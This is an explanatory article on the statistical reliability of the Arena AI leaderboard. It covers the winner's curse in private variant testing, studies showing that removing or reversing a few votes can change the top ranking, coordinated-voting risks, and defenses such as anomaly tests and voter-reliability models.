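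Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, sells detailed analyses of model performance to AI labs and other businesses. In June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

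TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* identifies the conflict of interest in its headline. None of these reports presents evidence that paying customers get better scores, and Arena would lose much of its value if labs stopped trusting the ranking. The more realistic concern is about rules, because Arena decides whether to publish the number and scores of private variants, and doing so would embarrass some of its customers. Arena's policy on unreleased models doesn't mention payment, so outsiders can't tell whether paying customers can test more variants.

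### Safeguards for any evaluator

An evaluator can avoid the winner's curse without giving up private testing. Suppose a company has ten variants of its model and can collect 20,000 votes.

#### A plan fixed in advance

Before the first vote, the company writes down how many variants it will test and how many votes each will get. The plan also covers the prompts and raters, how ties count, how the company will choose the winner and which result it will publish. Without a plan, the company can make these choices after seeing the results. For example, if it tests ten variants and can advertise whichever of five category rankings looks best, it has up to 50 chances to get a good ranking by luck.

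#### A count of every variant

The log should include variants that the company withdrew, tested twice or dropped after a technical fault. Readers who know how many variants the company tested can make a rough correction. For the best of ten variants, they can set the lower limit of the confidence interval 2.8 standard errors below the score instead of 1.96. With 1,000 votes per variant, that puts it 31 points below the score instead of 22.

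The count of privately tested models has to come from someone who can check it. Arena issues the anonymous labels for these models, so it could publish the number for each company. It couldn't count tests that a company runs with its own raters, but picking the best model from those tests doesn't inflate its Arena score through luck, because the Arena votes weren't used to pick it.

#### A fresh confirmation sample

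The company could give each of the ten variants 2,000 votes and publish the best score. If the variants are identical, that score would be 12 points too high on average, with a margin of ±15. The company would do better to give each variant 1,000 votes, pick the best, and use the other 10,000 votes to test that variant alone. It would then publish only the score from those 10,000 votes, which would have no selection bias and a margin of ±7.

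The drawback is that the company has fewer votes to choose with, so it will pick a slightly worse variant. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the loss is about 2 points on average. This small loss is worth accepting to get a trustworthy score.

The company must run the confirmation only once, because if it repeats a disappointing confirmation until it gets a good one, it is again publishing the best of several results. It also has to fix the number of votes in advance or use an anytime-valid method, since repeatedly checking the results can inflate a lead too.

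Collecting new votes from the same kind of raters corrects for a variant's lucky first score, but not for tuning to those raters' tastes. To check for that, the company needs raters and prompts that it didn't use to develop or choose the model. For a customer-service product, these could be customers asking their own questions. If the chosen variant leads by 30 points on Arena but has no lead among customers, the Arena result is little evidence of how well the product will work.

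#### Publication of every result

The rejected variants' scores let readers estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose 20 variants average 1480 with a standard deviation of 15 points, each score has a standard error of 11, and the best variant scores 1510. Noise accounts for 11²/15², or 54%, of the variance in scores. The best estimate of the winner's true score is therefore the average plus 46% of its 30-point lead, or 1494. This assumes that the true scores follow a bell curve, and 20 variants give only a rough idea of their spread.

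Companies may not want competitors to learn about unreleased products. When a company releases its chosen variant, Arena could publish the scores of all the tested variants under their anonymous labels. This would give readers the numbers they need without describing the rejected models.

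## How few votes can change a ranking

Even if an evaluator publishes every result, a close ranking can depend on very few votes. In a public sample of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed which model came first. The top two models were almost exactly tied, so the reversal is less surprising than it sounds. But a few dishonest voters can also change a close ranking, and a confidence interval doesn't account for them.

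### What one vote does to a score

If two models meet only each other, the gap between them in a Bradley-Terry fit is 174 × ln(wins/losses) Arena points. Removing one win lowers the gap by about 174 divided by the number of wins, and removing one loss raises it by about 174 divided by the number of losses.

| Votes on the pair | Win rate | Effect of removing a win | Effect of removing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
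| 100 | 50% | −3.5 points | +3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 50% | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| 1,000 | 90% | −0.19 | +1.7 |
| 10,000 | 50% | −0.03 | +0.03 |

Each vote matters less as votes accumulate. On the lopsided pair, one loss by the stronger model has as much influence as nine wins, because the fit already gave that model a high probability of winning.

In a fit with many models, removing one vote changes the gap between any two of them by about

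−174 × w × (y − p) × c.

Here y is 1 if the first model in the battle won and 0 if it lost, p is that model's fitted win rate, and w is the vote's weight. The last factor, c, is the covariance between the error in the estimated gap between the battle's two models and the error in the estimated gap that the evaluator cares about. It is usually largest when the battle includes one of the models the evaluator is comparing and that model has few other votes. A vote with an inverse-probability weight of 3 moves the evaluator's estimated gap about three times as far as the same vote with a weight of 1.

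Suppose A and B have never met, but each has played 1,000 battles against a much weaker model, C.

| | Wins against C | Losses to C | Lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 901 | 99 | 383.6 points |
| A | 900 | 100 | 381.7 |
| A without two of its losses | 900 | 98 | 385.2 |

B starts 2 points ahead of A. Removing two of A's losses, a thousandth of all the votes, puts A ahead. Removing B's wins instead would take 11 votes to put A ahead. B's lead has a margin of error of about ±51 points, so it is not good evidence that B is the better model.

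### The dropped-preferences study

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes a leaderboard. Trying every pair of votes in the Arena sample would mean refitting the scores 1.65 billion times, so they used an approximation that statisticians introduced in 2020:

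1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Choose two models on either side of a boundary, such as first and second place, starting with the smallest gap.
3. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them, with a formula like the one above.
4. Remove the votes that contribute most to the higher model's lead.
5. Refit the scores without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

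This took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. (The paper's written formula has an extra factor of p(1−p), which would understate the influence of upsets.) The last step confirms every reported reversal. But the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the ranking, because some votes have a large effect only when removed together. Each count below is therefore an upper limit on the fewest removals needed.

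| Dataset | Judges | Votes | Removals that changed first place | Share of votes | Removals that changed the group tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Arena | Language models | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
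| MT-Bench | Language models | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 |
| MT-Bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

The last column uses rankings that treat models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied. Search Arena needed fewer removals in that column because the tied group changes as soon as another model joins it.

The top two models in the Arena sample were versions of GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which one led, but its appendix shows that both influential votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects. When asked to compare the answers, GPT-5.1 rated GPT-4's clearly better both times. Removing a single battle also swapped 10th and 11th place.

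#### Why some datasets held up better

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also had only six models. In the Arena sample, most votes were on other models and hardly affected the gap at the top, which makes the percentage of votes needed to change the leader look smaller. Sports results also suggest that expert judging isn't the whole explanation. Changing the top basketball team took 17 of 109,892 games, while changing the top tennis player took six of 278 matches among ten players.

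A larger lead takes more vote removals to overturn. When Huang and colleagues left out the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes instead of two to change the Arena leader. Leaving out the second- to fifth-placed models raised the number to 63. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on votes from language models.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversing and adding votes. On the same Arena sample, removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine changed the leader. Reversing a vote usually has a larger effect than removing it, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. The paper's removal counts were higher than the first study's on several datasets (179 instead of 18 on WebDev Arena), perhaps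 partly because the two studies handled ties differently.

One or two well-chosen votes could swap some neighboring models in the Arena ranking, but the overall order was much more stable. Reversing 30 votes chosen to disrupt the overall order as much as possible changed the relative order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models. Reversing 30 random votes had almost no effect.

### Why a confidence interval doesn't answer the question

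A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in the votes. Worst-case removal drops only votes that support the leader, which would almost never happen by chance.

Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, about 575 each time, and the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 runs. All the other datasets kept their leader every time. Removing 1% of votes at random typically shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. The original Arena lead was probably smaller than that, since it disappeared in 23 runs, so anyone who looked at the confidence intervals would have called the result a tie.

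More votes narrow the interval, but they don't increase the share of votes that someone would have to remove to change the ranking. The table shows this for two models that meet directly, where one has an observed lead of 10 points.

| Decisive votes | Margin of error | Removals needed to erase the lead | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±22 points | 29 | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | ±7 | 288 | 2.9% |
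| 100,000 | ±2 | 2,880 | 2.9% |

If the votes are honest and independent, the interval is the better guide. A 10-point lead from 100,000 such votes is reliable, even though removing the 3% that most support it would erase it.

The interval can mislead when some votes are dishonest. Suppose A and B are equally good and 10,000 honest votes split evenly, but a group adds 300 votes for A. A now leads by 10 points with a margin of ±7, so its lead looks statistically significant, because the calculation counts the 300 extra votes as if they were honest. Something similar can happen without dishonesty if one enthusiastic visitor votes hundreds of times.

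Allowing for uncertainty makes a ranking harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted the changes needed to put a lower-ranked model so far ahead that the two models' intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order of their scores, but still often less than 1% of the votes.

### Coordinated voting

Researchers have found that organized voters could change a leaderboard's ranking with a small share of the votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang and colleagues altered the ranking in a simulated, offline copy of Arena with about a thousand votes, even though the models' names were hidden. They cite another 2025 study in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. These experiments don't show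 that anyone has changed the live leaderboard this way.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) links the problem to the Borda count, a voting system known to be vulnerable to strategic voting. A Bradley-Terry ranking shares this vulnerability because a model's place also depends on how its rivals perform against other models.

Careless votes do much less damage. Huang and colleagues describe a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Random votes pull win rates towards 50% without favoring any model, so changing a ranking takes far more of them than of votes that all push the same way.

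#### Does concentrating votes on the leaders help?

These studies didn't test whether showing leading models with close scores more often makes dishonest votes more or less powerful. The answer here is inferred from the formulas and depends on how the dishonest voters behave.

Suppose 1% of voters always choose model A over model B and the rest are evenly split. A then leads by about 3.5 rating points, whether the pair has 1,000 votes or 100,000. Showing the pair four times as often cuts the influence of each vote to a quarter, but the dishonest voters also cast four times as many votes, so A's lead stays the same.

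Concentrating honest votes reduces the effect of dishonest ones if the dishonest voting stops. The 300 extra votes in the earlier example create a 10-point lead among 10,000 honest votes, but a lead of less than 3 points among 40,000.

Concentrating votes on the top models makes it easier for a group to manipulate the ranking of one of them. On an evenly sampled board of 100 models, that model appears in one battle in 50. If the evaluator samples only the top ten, it appears in one battle in five, so the group wastes less effort on other battles. Methods that drop weak models early add another risk, because a model eliminated by dishonest votes gets no later votes to correct the mistake.

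Inverse-probability weights shift some of the risk that a few votes will change the ranking to rarely shown pairs. In the earlier three-model cycle, each vote on a rare pair counted eight times as much as a vote on the common pair. A minimum sampling probability for every pair limits how large these weights can get.

### Defenses

#### Arena's 2024 test for unusual voters

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. If only a tenth of earlier voters made the same choice, the vote gets a p-value of about 0.1. The test adds up −2 ln(p) over a user's votes and flags the user if the total exceeds a limit. Five votes with p-values of 0.1 add up to 23.0, just above the five-vote limit of 21.2 at the stricter of the two settings they tried. The test checks each user at five random points in their first 100 votes, so users can't plan around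 the checks.

They tried it on 25 anomalous users, whom they had picked by hand for repetitive or meaningless prompts, and 25 normal users. At the stricter setting, the results were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

The test caught only 52% of the anomalous users, and because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The users it missed didn't always behave abnormally. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure matches the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14).

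The high share of correct flags also depends on half the test users being anomalous. If 100 of 10,000 users were anomalous and the same rates applied, the test would flag 52 of them along with 396 normal users, so removing everyone it flagged would mostly remove normal users.

None of the 25 anomalous users was chosen for coordinated voting, which is harder to spot. When two models are evenly matched, about half of earlier voters chose each one, so no single vote looks unusual. An evaluator would have to look for patterns across many users.

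#### Estimating each voter's reliability

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the models' scores and the voters' reliability together. It multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number for each voter. The number is high for someone who usually agrees with the overall ranking, near zero for someone who votes at random and negative for someone who usually votes against the ranking. The evaluator can then warn or exclude voters with low numbers. In simulations with altered votes, the method identified anomalous voters and produced scores that were 30% as inconsistent as ordinary Elo ratings.

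The method needs many votes per person. The analysis included only people with at least 50 votes, but the original data had 33,000 votes from 13,000 internet addresses, or about 2.5 each. The method also treats agreement with the majority as reliability, so it could give less influence to an honest voter with unusual tastes.

#### Random assignment and limits per user

Random assignment prevents voters from choosing which models to compare. Arena doesn't count votes from the mode where users pick the models. It has counted votes from battles inside ordinary chats since May 2026. These battles may be harder to exploit because the site decides when they happen.

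A limit on counted votes per user would keep one person from dominating a close pair, but it would also exclude some votes from honest enthusiasts. In its FAQ, Arena invites users to submit as many votes as they like and doesn't mention a limit. However, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, whose authors worked with Arena's developers, lists rate limits, bot protection and detection of malicious users among Arena's existing defenses. The researchers estimate that the existing and added defenses together substantially raise the cost of an attack. Arena's April 2026 evaluation policy doesn't describe how its filter for anomalous voting patterns works.

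An evaluator can also calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole users instead of single votes. The intervals then widen if a few people cast many of the votes, though the method doesn't correct for a group that votes the same way from many accounts.

#### Published sensitivity checks

Huang and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive a ranking is to removing votes before publishing it. If the ranking is fragile, Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest reporting it more cautiously, collecting more votes on the relevant models or delaying an update. They don't treat fragility as proof that the votes are invalid.

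Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can run these checks on the released votes, but only Arena can run them on all the votes. To check for coordinated voting, it would be more useful to remove all the votes from one user, one day or one group of similar accounts at a time. A dishonest campaign's votes are more likely to be grouped in one of these ways than to match the set of individual votes that affects the ranking most.

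The evaluator shouldn't delete votes just because they are influential. The two votes in the Arena sample may have come from people who preferred a shorter answer. Routinely removing upsets would favor the models already ahead.
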